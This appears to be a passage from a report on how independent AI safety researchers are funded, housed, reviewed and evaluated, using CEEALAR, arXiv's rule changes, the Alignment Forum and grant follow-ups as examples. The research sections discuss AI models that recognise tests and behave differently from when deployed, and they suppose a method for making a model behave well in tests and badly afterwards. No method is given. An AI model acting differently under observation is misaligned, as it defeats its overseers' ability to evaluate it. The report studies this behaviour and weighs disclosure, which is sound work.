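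The appeal's figures are also inconsistent. CEEALAR said its 2026 funding gap was £330,000, or about 90% of its projected budget. But £330,000 is 122% of the £270,000 budget, and adding the £30,000 urgently needed for a roof at risk of collapse brings the total to only £300,000. The percentage would be right for a budget of about £367,000. The larger figure may include reserves, since CEEALAR wanted to build up at least 18 months of funding, or it may come from another version of the budget. The dollar amounts have the same mismatch, so a currency error doesn't explain it.

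A copy of the appeal on Manifund had raised $3,226 of a $150,000 goal by May 2026. The page was several years old and the total includes gifts to earlier appeals, so this appeal raised even less. CEEALAR depends mainly on institutions for funding. In November 2025, 16% of its budget came from other sources, such as alumni and paying guests, and it hoped to raise that share to 30%.

CEEALAR nevertheless survived past March. In April 2026 its website was taking applications and said it had 15 to 20 residents, and in May the effective altruism movement's main website still listed the scheme as *Grantee Residency*. The donor who paid for those months has not been publicly named, and there is no later news of the charity's finances. By April the Charity Commission had not published its accounts for the year to October 2025, but they weren't due until the end of August. Anyone planning a stay can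 look them up and ask how many months of costs the charity's reserves would cover. If it closed, Hanna would lose less than a sponsored project would, since her grant would be in her own account, but she might have to find somewhere to live within a few weeks.

### Which benefits need the same building

In its appeal, CEEALAR lists things it believes nobody can reproduce remotely: living beside people who think about similar questions, chance conversations that lead to joint work, daily contact with staff, and friends who notice when somebody is struggling. By contrast, it says, conferences happen a few times a year and co-working spaces close in the evening.

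Camille Berger, who stayed for a month, recalled on Manifund that she had been more focused and productive than she had been in a long time. She thought her project would have been very difficult elsewhere without a silent workspace and motivated colleagues. Hanna could rent a quiet desk in Kraków, but motivated colleagues are harder to buy. A weekly video call might partly substitute for them, but nobody has compared residents with similar people who received money and a remote group instead. CEEALAR claims large gains in productivity, but it tells residents in its compulsory exit survey, the *End of Stay Report*, that their answers help it convince funders.

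Living with colleagues has risks too, because people who fall out can't get away from each other by going home. A friend of Ujvari's who had visited several times commented on the appeal that mixing home and work can create difficult relationships, though he knew of no serious incident and thought the two spaces were well separated. The operations manager similarly wrote in his Manifund comments that the charity's serious failures had mostly hurt staff, through burnout. Both men had reasons to defend the place.

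CEEALAR's supporters disagree about how structured its residents' stays should be. The charity planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people and two long hackathons, and asked readers whether it should favour such programmes over open-ended stays. One commenter answered that the field already has plenty of fellowships but lacks a place where people can work without constantly performing for funders. The commenter accepted that some residents would slack off, but thought a few exceptional ones would make up for them. Chris Leong preferred structured programmes because CEEALAR would learn more from trying them, although he didn't want it to simply imitate MATS. Peter Barnett was happy for it to do so, because MATS now rejects many people who could use another chance to prove themselves.

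In its reply, CEEALAR agreed that funders find subsidised housing vague and a fellowship with tracked results much easier to evaluate, so the pressure towards structure comes partly from what donors can measure. CEEALAR also said that some residents drift when they have too little structure, while established researchers benefit most from uninterrupted time. In April 2026 its application page still offered open-ended stays for independent work, with optional activities. Hanna, who ran the same ambiguous experiment three times, might gain more from having to explain her progress on a fixed date, which she could do without being in Blackpool, than from another month of quiet.

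CEEALAR has also helped inspire at least one other institute, Cavendish Labs, according to Derik K, who donated to CEEALAR through Manifund. Cavendish Labs started in a Vermont village, where researchers planned to live together and work on AI safety and pandemic prevention. Unlike CEEALAR, it set out to do its own research, so newcomers had to want to work on its projects as well as live there. Its status in 2026 is unclear. Both institutes accepted a less convenient location in return for low rents, but some of CEEALAR's admirers would have preferred a better location, even at higher rents. Austin Chen of Manifund invited proposals for something similar in California, because Blackpool was too far away for people there to visit.

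A shared office provides colleagues but not housing. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) hosted Pivotal's fellows from February to April 2026, and they worked alongside established researchers between workshops. A newcomer there can meet people from several organisations, which is harder in a house of 20 people in Blackpool. But London rents would take much of Hanna's $60,000. She might get a place at LISA by joining a programme based there. If she wanted only a desk, she would have to ask about prices and whom it admits.

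A short meeting may provide much of the benefit. At least one part-time AI safety research programme in 2026 brought its participants together for a week and then continued remotely for eight to ten weeks. Once people know each other, they are probably more willing to share an unfinished draft or admit that an experiment has failed. Although this arrangement can't reproduce daily observation or chance conversations over dinner, it suits people who can leave home for a week but not for a year, including many of the people with families and mortgages whom Catalyze worried about.

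### Computing for people without an institution

Hanna can buy computing without an institution. She can rent processors by the hour, download open-weight models (whose makers publish the numerical parameters) and pay an AI company each time she queries one of its commercial models. Her main problem is the cost. Public supercomputing centres could reduce it, but they usually allocate time to universities, companies and other registered organisations.

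Suppose a researcher wants 10,000 conversations with a commercial model, each 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, at $10 per million tokens. This costs $2,000, and testing five models costs $10,000. If she instead rents processors at $2.50 an hour, $10,000 pays for 4,000 hours, enough to run eight of them for about three weeks. She could retrain a small open-weight model many times in those weeks. Training a leading model from scratch would cost thousands of times as much.

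CBAI, an AI safety group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, offered this amount in its nine-week, in-person summer fellowship in 2026. Each of the 30 fellows received up to $10,000 in computing credits or access to processors, as well as a $10,000 stipend, housing and weekly mentoring, according to AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. Computing is perhaps the easiest kind of support to provide remotely, since Hanna would use the same data centre from Kraków as from Cambridge. The reason to tie it to a fellowship is that the organisers can see what the fellows are doing, and a mentor may stop someone from spending $8,000 on a badly designed experiment.

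If Hanna doesn't move, ordinary grants are the most likely source of funding for her computing. She can include the cost in a proposal to the Transformative AI Fund or Lightcone Commons. CLR covers its affiliates' work expenses, though the current four seem to do mainly conceptual work. CEEALAR has said it wants to provide computing, but not how much. AI companies have also run schemes that give outside researchers free credits for their models. OpenAI's offered up to $1,000, which would pay for half of the conversations Hanna has budgeted for one model. These schemes change often, so she would need to check whether they are open and whether the application form requires an institution.

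A grant for computing also has to match the way research proceeds. Hanna won't know how many conversations she needs until she has seen the first few hundred, and unused credits may expire. A small initial grant, with more if the first results are promising, would suit her better than a single payment of $10,000. A fellowship can work this way because somebody sees the early results, but it would be harder for a fund with hundreds of recipients.

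### Research that money can't buy access to

Hanna can study only part of her question from home. She can give a commercial model two versions of a task, one of which looks like a test, and compare its behaviour. But the model might recognise the test and behave the same way in both versions. To find out, she would want to examine its internal activity while it answers. She can do that with an open-weight model, but with a closed one she sees only the text the company returns, which may not include the model's full reasoning.

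She could do the internal work on open-weight models and hope that the findings apply to closed ones. This is reasonable if she wants to know whether something can happen at all. If she finds that an open model recognises tests, companies have a reason to check whether theirs do too. The plan is weaker if she wants to know how often a particular company's best model does it, because that model may be larger or trained differently.

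For similar reasons, an outsider can't normally study a model before its release, compare versions saved at different stages of its training, or use a version from which the company has removed the safeguards. She also can't see how a company uses its models internally or what its monitoring has detected. Even on the public service, a company may suspend an account that sends thousands of deliberately provocative prompts, and Hanna would have no institution to vouch for her if she appealed.

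A company could in principle give a vetted researcher in Kraków the same access as one in London. It would mainly need to know who she is, bind her by contract and trust her computer's security. Employers normally arrange these things, but a researcher wouldn't get them from a room at CEEALAR or an affiliation with RIIS 2.0. An institute could do this for its members, but it would have to check their work far more closely than virtual institutes do now, and accept responsibility if one of them leaked something.

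Until an institute does this, Hanna's best chance is to work with a researcher at the company. She could design the test and try it on an open-weight model, then ask the researcher to run it on the closed one. The company would still decide whether to allow the test and whether she could publish the result.

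## Quality control without an employer

If Hanna makes a mistake in an experiment at a university or company, her employer has several chances to notice, because the same people hire her, see her work, read her drafts and decide whether to keep her. Independent researchers face checks at the same four points: admission to a scheme, the work itself, publication, and renewal of support. But different people usually make each check and they rarely share what they find, so the volunteer who moderates Hanna's preprint doesn't know what her funder thought of her proposal.

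| Checkpoint | Who checks | What they see | Cost | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Fund managers, staff or volunteers | An application, earlier work, sometimes an interview | Minutes to hours per applicant; about £1,560 for a six-week stay at CEEALAR | Mistakes in research that hasn't happened yet |
| Work in progress | A mentor, manager or colleague | Plans and early results, and raw data if they ask | About 50 hours a year for a weekly meeting | Mistakes the mentor would also make; anything the researcher hides |
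| Publication | Moderators, forum members or reviewers | The finished text, sometimes with data and code | Minutes for a moderator, hours for a reviewer | Invented data; experiments the author left out |
| Renewal | A funder or employer | Reports and publications | Usually a few hours per grant | Polished work that is wrong |

### Admission

Two volunteers at RIIS 2.0 can judge whether Hanna is a genuine scholar, but not a paper she will write next year, and the institute doesn't endorse its members' work. A funder can't judge that paper in advance either, although it can at least assess her plan.

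A clear written proposal used to show that an applicant could think about a problem at length, but a chatbot can now produce one in minutes. A funder can still ask applicants on a call about an earlier project, including why they chose a particular measure and what result would have changed their mind. Half-hour calls with all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project would have taken 400 hours, but calls with the 101 on its shortlist would have taken about 50. However, calls disadvantage people who are nervous or weak in spoken English.

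RIIS 2.0's rule against applicants with proven misconduct works only if somebody has investigated them. A university would normally do this, but a researcher who has never had an employer may have a clean record because nobody was responsible for investigating.

### Work in progress

A mistake is easiest to fix before the researcher has built on it. At one hour a week, a mentor would spend about 50 hours a year on Hanna, which is a lot to ask of a specialist but much less than the time a bad research design can waste.

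The mentor mostly sees what Hanna chooses to show. If she describes her results in a call, the mentor may notice a weak argument but not that she dropped the transcripts that didn't fit. CLR's quarterly reports have the same limitation. CEEALAR's staff see residents every day, but they can't detect a coding error through everyday contact.

Closer supervision also conflicts with independence, because an institute that directs its members' work turns them into ordinary employees. But without any review, the institute would lend its name to work it knows nothing about. The most promising compromise is probably to check the evidence and let researchers choose their own questions. Before her main experiment, Hanna could write down what she expects, how she will measure it and how many conversations she will run. Someone at the institute could later compare the paper with this plan without judging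 whether the question was interesting.

An institute could also rerun the analysis in a random tenth of its members' papers. If members publish 50 papers a year and each check takes eight hours, the checks would take 40 hours a year. A member who publishes one paper a year would have a 10% chance of being checked in a given year and about a 41% chance of being checked at least once in five years. Open data of the kind IGDORE expects would make the checks easier.

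Review works much less well for conceptual research. Wentworth thinks the field lacks the right frames, so he and a reviewer might disagree about what counts as evidence. A reviewer can still find a gap in a proof, but their criticism of the approach may just reflect a preference for their own.

### The Alignment Forum as peer review

Hanna's quickest route to expert readers is the AI Alignment Forum, an alignment research site the LessWrong team launched in 2018. Its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* describes immediate publication and distributed rating of quality as a modern form of peer review. The Forum then had 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Anyone else can submit a post, which appears on LessWrong immediately and enters a queue for the Forum. The Forum promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation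 for a rejection.

This is far faster than a journal. The readers include specialists, their criticism is public, and the author can correct the post the same day. But nobody has to read it. A journal editor asks particular people to assess a whole paper, whereas a Forum member may promote a post because the idea is interesting, without having run the code or checked the proof. If nobody objects to Hanna's post, she can't tell whether her readers found no mistakes or never looked for any.

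Membership is hard to get. According to the FAQ, the Forum is likely to offer it only after several existing members are excited about someone's work, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, one researcher complained that moderators had refused him after a long and opaque process, and that he couldn't answer comments on a post he had co-written. An administrator replied that members are more like curators than authors, because each can promote anything. The FAQ says authors can now respond to comments on their promoted posts, so that part of the complaint may be out of date. But a post arguing that the members share a mistaken assumption still needs approval from a member or an administrator.

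### arXiv's rules for newcomers

arXiv reaches many more machine-learning researchers. Its volunteer moderators check that a paper is scholarly and fits its subject category, but they don't review it or give feedback. So a paper's presence on arXiv is weak evidence that it is correct.

AI-written papers have made even this limited check hard to keep up. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv almost doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions to the artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold over the same period, according to The Insider. arXiv has tightened its rules four times since October 2025.

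The first change, in computer science, requires review articles and position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new results, to pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them (*Attention Authors* (2025)). The Decoder reported that arXiv attributed the change to the large number of such papers it was receiving, many of them AI-generated. The change doesn't affect Hanna's experiment, but a newcomer who wants to argue that the field has overlooked some risk will often write a position paper, and now has to convince reviewers before posting it on arXiv.

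arXiv's endorsement rule, which changed in January 2026, matters more to Hanna. An institutional email address used to be enough for a first submission, but a first-time author now needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. An address from RIIS 2.0 therefore won't get Hanna's first paper onto arXiv. It might help with later mathematics papers, because *Math Endorsement* requires both an institutional address and an earlier paper for automatic endorsement, but only if arXiv accepts the institute's address as institutional.

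The new rule is fairer in one respect, because a student at Stanford now needs an endorsement too. But the student can ask a supervisor, while Hanna may have to write to strangers. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject, but not to verify that it is correct. Some endorsers still don't want the work. One astronomer refuses every request, and another academic asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review.

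An independent researcher complained about arXiv's endorsement system in *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher says they disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and that arXiv replied, "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only one side of the exchange. A mentor or an institute could help such newcomers with little effort by introducing them to endorsers who would read a draft.

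In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously unchecked AI output, such as references that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. After the ban, authors must get each new paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that authors are responsible for whatever their tools produce (404 Media). Moderators can easily spot a leftover chatbot remark, but as The Next Web points out, the rule won't stop people who submit fluent papers with invented data. The rule could therefore penalize an honest newcomer who forgets to check a reference list more than someone who fabricates data carefully.

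Since 1 October 2026, authors may submit only two papers per calendar month. Rejected papers count toward the limit, and a joint paper counts only for the person who uploads it. Dietterich explains that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks (quoted in Gault 2026). Hanna writes perhaps one paper a year, so the cap would not limit her and might get her a faster decision.

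It is too early to say whether the cap works. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but the daily rate was only about 1% higher than in September, which has one day fewer. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools.

Some AI-written papers cause problems even when they are correct. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish report about arXiv, describes people outside the profession posting AI-made solutions to hard mathematical problems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard objects that such papers are often badly explained, and that human understanding matters as well as correctness. If an independent researcher posts a proof they can't explain, someone else has to work out the explanation.

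### AI-written text on LessWrong

LessWrong has stricter rules about wording. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text. A later policy, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires established users to put AI text in marked blocks. Software rejects any user's post if it looks too much like unmarked AI writing. Users may include ideas they developed with a model's help, but they have to write them up themselves, and even phrases borrowed from the model count as AI text.

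One defender of the policy said it was meant to preserve writing as testimony, so that readers can assume authors mean what they write. An established author objected in the comments that the marked blocks don't distinguish light assistance from heavy and look like a warning to ignore the contents. By his reading of the policy, he would have had to mark several of his own popular posts this way.

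Hanna's first language is Polish, so she might want a model to improve her English, and she can't use one for her first post. This is a nuisance, but she can submit her own rougher prose instead. False alarms are worse. If the software wrongly rejects 2% of human-written posts, and 500 newcomers submit posts they wrote themselves, ten of them will be turned away, and they have no reputation to appeal to. A newcomer who studied the site's moderation decisions was surprised by how many posts the site rejected (*A letter to the editor*).

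Disclosure alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. When the EA Forum asked authors to declare their use of AI, some people added needless declarations, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily. In July 2026 the forum began trying automatic labels instead.

### Journals, conferences and The Unjournal

The main machine-learning conferences don't charge for submission or require an employer, and they hide authors' names from reviewers. Many use the website OpenReview, which can take up to two weeks to approve an account without an institutional email address, so Hanna should register well before the deadline. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal with no deadlines, may suit her better. Its reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the claims, rather than how important the result is.

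A reviewer typically spends a few unpaid hours on a paper and rarely reruns the experiments. The verdict depends heavily on who the reviewers are. At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, two committees separately judged 882 papers and disagreed about 23% of them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence against Hanna's paper, and a funder shouldn't treat a single acceptance as proof of quality.

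Reviewers may also change papers less than authors expect. 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by *Nature*, describes how Ruslan Rust and colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions. The main conclusions had changed substantially in only 10%, and revised conclusions were more often cautious than confident. However, the team compared only abstracts, and only those of papers that journals had accepted, so the comparison leaves out rejections, which may be peer review's main effect.

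The Unjournal pays experts, usually a few hundred dollars each, to assess research that is already public, then posts their reports and ratings alongside any reply from the authors. Readers can see what the evaluators thought was wrong, which an ordinary journal acceptance doesn't show. Hanna could keep her paper on her own website without needing a journal's approval. But The Unjournal mostly covers economics and other quantitative social science, so it would suit someone who studies the economic effects of AI better than it would suit Hanna. The evaluators can also miss invented data, because they start from the same finished paper as anyone else.

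### How affiliation affects reviewers

How much the word "Independent" on Hanna's paper harms her depends on whether reviewers can see it.

*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports the most useful experiment. Four people reviewed each paper submitted to a computer science conference, and only two of them could see who the authors were and where they worked. Seeing this information multiplied the odds that a reviewer recommended acceptance by 1.58 for papers from top universities and by 2.10 for papers from top companies. A paper with a 20% chance of a favourable review from someone who couldn't see this information would have a chance of about 28% with someone who could if it came from a top university, and about 34% if it came from a top company.

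An older study directly tested the effect of an obscure affiliation. In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments to the same journals, under invented names and institutions. Three journals noticed. Of the other nine, eight rejected the article, often citing serious flaws in method. The study had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under prestigious names, so some of the rejections may only reflect how inconsistent reviewers are.

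Both studies support hiding authors' names. Neither compared "Independent" with an ordinary university or a virtual institute, so there is no good estimate of how much RIIS 2.0's name would help Hanna. Hiding names would not fully protect her, because reviewers may recognise a paper they have already seen on arXiv or LessWrong.

### Renewal of support

Unlike a reviewer, a funder can stop a bad project by refusing a second grant. But by then it has already paid for the first year, and it may have little evidence of the work's quality. SFF doesn't ask for reports, and AISI's monthly milestones show more clearly whether someone is keeping to the plan than whether the results are true.

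Counting papers has become a worse test now that AI tools can produce papers in bulk. It also penalises researchers who abandon a bad idea early. When a project shrinks along the way, as Hobbhahn described, a funder that reads only the final paper may never learn why.

A funder could pay an outside specialist to examine one result closely before renewing a grant. A $500 review would cost less than 1% of Hanna's $60,000 grant. The specialist could ask for raw transcripts and failed experiments, which a journal reviewer seldom sees. Hanna and the funder should choose the result together, since she would probably pick her best one if she chose alone. Funders with hundreds of small grants couldn't review every one, but they could select some at random.

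### Ethics review and dangerous findings

A commercial board could have reviewed the half of Hanna's study that involved human readers. These boards usually charge several hundred dollars or more. In the United States, the federal rules on human research apply mainly to institutions that receive federal money, so they may not cover an individual with a private grant, but journals often ask for approval anyway.

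Responsibility depends on the arrangement. RIIS 2.0 would let Hanna decide whether to seek a review, and under European data protection law she would normally be responsible for her readers' personal data. A fiscal sponsor that employed her, such as Ashgro, would be legally responsible for the project, so it would have good reason to insist on a review. CLR has the same reason because it employs its affiliates. A funder that only gives her a grant usually takes on much less responsibility, though it can make ethics approval a condition.

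No comparable committee exists for most dangerous findings. Suppose Hanna discovers a reliable way to make a model behave well in tests and badly afterwards. AI companies would need to know about it, but it would also help anyone who wanted to pass off a harmful model as safe. An employer might have a security team or a manager who could stop her from publishing. Without an employer, she has to decide by herself whether to put other people's safety ahead of a paper she badly needs for her next grant.

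Leaving such decisions to individuals is risky even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If ten people independently discover something too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. Hanna should therefore give some weight to the possibility that others have found the same thing and chosen to keep quiet.

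She could privately tell the companies whose models are affected and ask two specialists with no stake in the paper whether to publish the details. An institute could keep a list of such specialists for its members, which would cost little and wouldn't restrict what they study. She has to ask before she posts anything, because a submission to the Alignment Forum appears on LessWrong while the moderators are still deciding. She would also need to show her funder the result in confidence, or she would appear to have done nothing for months.

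## Evidence on research output

Hanna's funder can pay a specialist to check whether her paper is sound. It is much harder to find out whether the $60,000 made a difference, because she might have written the same paper in the evenings after work, or a better one in a job. Hardly anyone has tried to measure how much support for independent researchers adds to research, and the few attempts cover one fund's grants, the house in Blackpool and a short training programme.

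### What a good test needs

Anyone who runs such a test should decide in advance what counts as output. It could be a published paper, a forum post that other researchers build on, or a failed experiment that saves someone else six months of work. Papers are the easiest to count, but researchers who know their funder counts papers will write more of them.

The judge should also have nothing to gain from the answer. An organisation raising money wants its members to have done well, and grateful members may want the same.

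The hardest part of evaluating a programme's effect on research output is finding a fair comparison group. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes a counterfactual evaluation as one that compares a programme's participants with non-participants who resemble them in every other way. Rejected applicants are usually a poor comparison because funders try to pick the best people, who may have done better even without the programme.

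Awarding grants by lottery would solve this. Suppose a fund has 40 applicants whom it considers equally good, and money for 20. It draws lots, waits two years, and then pays reviewers $500 per applicant to assess each one's best work without knowing who got a grant. The reviews would cost $20,000, a third of Hanna's grant. But 40 people are too few. If 50% of the funded people and 30% of the others produced something good, the fund would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that difference from luck. Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants in their latest cycle, so a trial with 180 people is conceivable, but nobody in the field appears to have run one.

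Such a trial would test grants. To test an institute, a funder would have to give everyone the same grant and then offer half of them membership.

### Grants from 2018 and 2019

The closest thing to an outside evaluation of grants, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, dates from 2021. Sempere looked up what had become of the people and projects the fund supported in November 2018 and April 2019. He chose these rounds so that every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. To get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and consulted few other people.

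| Sempere's assessment | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest, a sensible precaution in a small field. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the review, had received $70,000 in one of the two rounds, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* grant report.

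Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% by number and about 41% by money. Both figures count the six grants with very little information as failures. The success rate is 65% (11 of 17) without those six, and would be 74% (17 of 23) if all six had gone well. Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate" but didn't show how he got it. He may have meant the share of money, or the six grants that beat expectations, which are 35% of the 17 he could assess. He was partly disappointed by the result, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

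The missing information matters a lot, partly because it concerns some of the larger grants. The six obscure grants averaged about $48,000, and the other 17 about $30,000. Sempere first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. The true success rate is therefore probably above 48%, but nobody can tell by how much. Hanna could easily end up in the same row of the table as the obscure grants if she found something dangerous and told only the AI companies.

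Even with perfect information, 23 grants are a small sample. A fund with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 30% to 67% could plausibly have 11 successes out of 23.

The meaning of "expected" is also unclear, since Sempere's grades depend on hopes that nobody had written down as a standard. He published only two of his individual assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming Miles received one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, and he graded the result better than expected. He added that what mattered was whether the viewers became researchers or donors, or whether the videos changed society more broadly, and that this was hard to measure. The other assessment covered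 a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow, which its organiser said had survived and become financially independent. Sempere graded it as successful as expected.

Both grades look reasonable, but neither is about research. Sempere kept the other 21 assessments private because he thought a mistaken bad verdict could do a grantee disproportionate harm. Some of the fund's managers saw them and found them at least somewhat useful. His reason is good, but outsiders can't check most of the table.

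Many of the grants were not for independent research. In the April 2019 round, the fund made 21 grants worth $875,150, but by its descriptions only five, worth $140,000, clearly paid for independent research. Three organisations received a total of $250,000 in unrestricted donations, and other grants paid for a biosecurity summit, a careers workshop and a postdoctoral post at Harvard. Sempere gave no separate success rate for independent researchers, and changing one grade would have moved a rate based on those five grants by 20 percentage points.

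The fund had planned a better check for three of the five. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended them, wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation, would assess the quality of the work. An alignment researcher who reads a theory carefully should learn more about it than someone who looks up its author. MIRI had received $50,000 in the same round, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with the fund, but it had little to gain from flattering these three people. Any assessments it made don't seem to be public.

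Expert judges wouldn't have settled every case either. In the same report, Oliver Habryka explained why he recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, then a PhD student working on how to measure and limit an AI system's impact on its surroundings. Habryka thought this work very unlikely to bring much progress on what he considered the core problems, and said researchers he had spoken to agreed. He recommended the grant because he admired how Turner worked and because other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about the topic. Even if Turner had done exactly what he proposed, the two groups of researchers could reasonably have disagreed about whether the grant had succeeded.

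Sempere's most useful finding for funders is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform significantly better. He suggested a model in which people start a project unpaid, show that they can do it and then get paid, though he noted that it has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it favours people with savings. The finding fits the views of Hobbhahn and Gleave, who both worried about untrained people working alone. But experienced people might also have done good work without the grant, and Sempere had no comparison group to test this.

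No one appears to have repeated the exercise for the hundreds of grants the fund made afterwards. The nearest equivalent is Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, in which a blogger who gives small grants in many fields followed up with the people he had funded in late 2021 and early 2024. He relied on grantees' own accounts, and listed projects that had sent no update. Many grantees hadn't sent one, some because his request had gone to their spam folder.

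### CEEALAR's productivity figures

CEEALAR, the charity that houses researchers in Blackpool, said in its November 2025 appeal for a new roof that it had hosted 66 grantees so far that year, 36% more than the year before. It also said that these grantees had been 106% more productive than they would otherwise have been, and that 89% of the people it asked said CEEALAR was "more impactful" than EAG, effective altruism's main series of conferences.

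The number of grantees is the easiest figure to interpret. An increase of 36% implies about 49 grantees in 2024, when a shortage of money had left many rooms empty. CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023* gives 60 for 2023, so most of the growth was a recovery. The figure also measures only how many people stayed there, not what they produced.

A productivity gain of 106% would mean that residents got slightly more than twice as much done as they would have elsewhere. CEEALAR didn't say how many people it asked, what it asked them or what it meant by productivity. The figure probably comes from residents' own estimates, since nobody can observe what the same person would have done elsewhere in the same three months. Residents may have given these estimates in the exit survey that CEEALAR uses to persuade funders, but the charity hasn't said so.

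Residents' estimates of how much their stay helped them differ a lot. On CEEALAR's *Our Alumni* page, a woman who stayed for a month estimates that she gained at least eight productive hours a week, or 20% of a 40-hour week. An earlier resident, who was studying mathematics and statistics, thought he would have learned only half as much anywhere else, a gain of 100%. Both could be right, because someone who would otherwise have had to take a full-time job gains far more than someone who already had a quiet room at home.

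An average can hide this variation. If nine residents each reported a gain of 20% and one reported 880%, the average would be 106%. The person who reported 880% might be honest, because somebody with only four free hours a week would gain that much from working full-time. The median would be more informative, as would the individual answers with names removed.

The comparison with EAG is even weaker evidence. A conference lasts a few days and a typical stay lasts months, so it would be surprising if most residents preferred the conference. The comparison also doesn't help a donor decide between funding CEEALAR and paying the same people to work from home.

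Self-assessments are still useful because residents know best whether they could concentrate and what got in their way, and they can report facts that others can check, such as a finished paper. They are much less reliable on what they would have done elsewhere, especially when they are grateful to their hosts and know that their answers help to raise money. CEEALAR could improve the evidence with little effort by asking people on arrival how many hours they worked in the past month and what they expect to finish, then repeating the questions later. It planned to follow up with alumni after 6, 12 and 24 months as part of a new measurement system for 2026, but no results have appeared yet.

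CEEALAR's older records are more informative. Its fundraising post *Concrete outputs after 29 months* (CEEALAR, 2020) lists what residents had produced since it opened in May 2018, including five published papers, two preprints, 102 posts on the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and 23 other pieces of writing. Residents had spent about 11,800 days there in total, or 32 person-years, which works out to one published paper for every six and a half person-years. Many residents were taking courses, organising events or looking for jobs, which may help explain why this rate seems low for a research institute.

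For many items, CEEALAR also estimated how likely they were to exist without it, which hardly any other organisation does. Readers can use these estimates to work out how much of the output CEEALAR could claim. If a post had an 80% chance of existing anyway, CEEALAR should get credit for a fifth of it.

| Items by one resident, November 2019 to October 2020 | Estimated chance without CEEALAR | Credit to CEEALAR |
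|---|---|---|
| 19 forum posts, mostly on existential risk strategy, written or guided by the head of a research organisation | 80% | 3.8 posts |
| 6 pieces on AI safety | 0% for one, 25% for five | 4.75 pieces |
| 19 blog posts, many on education and reading | 1% for 17, 5% for two | 18.7 posts |

By these estimates, CEEALAR added almost five times as many blog posts on general subjects as posts on existential risk strategy. The same list includes a journal article on whether deliberately infecting volunteers could speed up COVID-19 vaccine development. The article had an estimated 70% chance of appearing anyway, so CEEALAR could claim about a third of the credit. The AI safety pieces are the best evidence in CEEALAR's favour, because they fall within its mission and it claimed most of the credit for them.

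CEEALAR didn't say who made the estimates, and even a resident's own figure of "1%" would be a guess. But donors could argue about each item. CEEALAR's reporting has since become vaguer. In its report for the year to October 2024, it said that grantees had done AI safety work which they later published, but not how much. When a reader of the 2025 appeal asked for success stories, CEEALAR named ML4Good, whose British organisers met in Blackpool, as the organisation it had probably helped most. ML4Good runs training camps, so any effect on research would come later, through the people it trains.

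### The evaluation of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-based programme, puts newcomers into small teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin (2024) concluded that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

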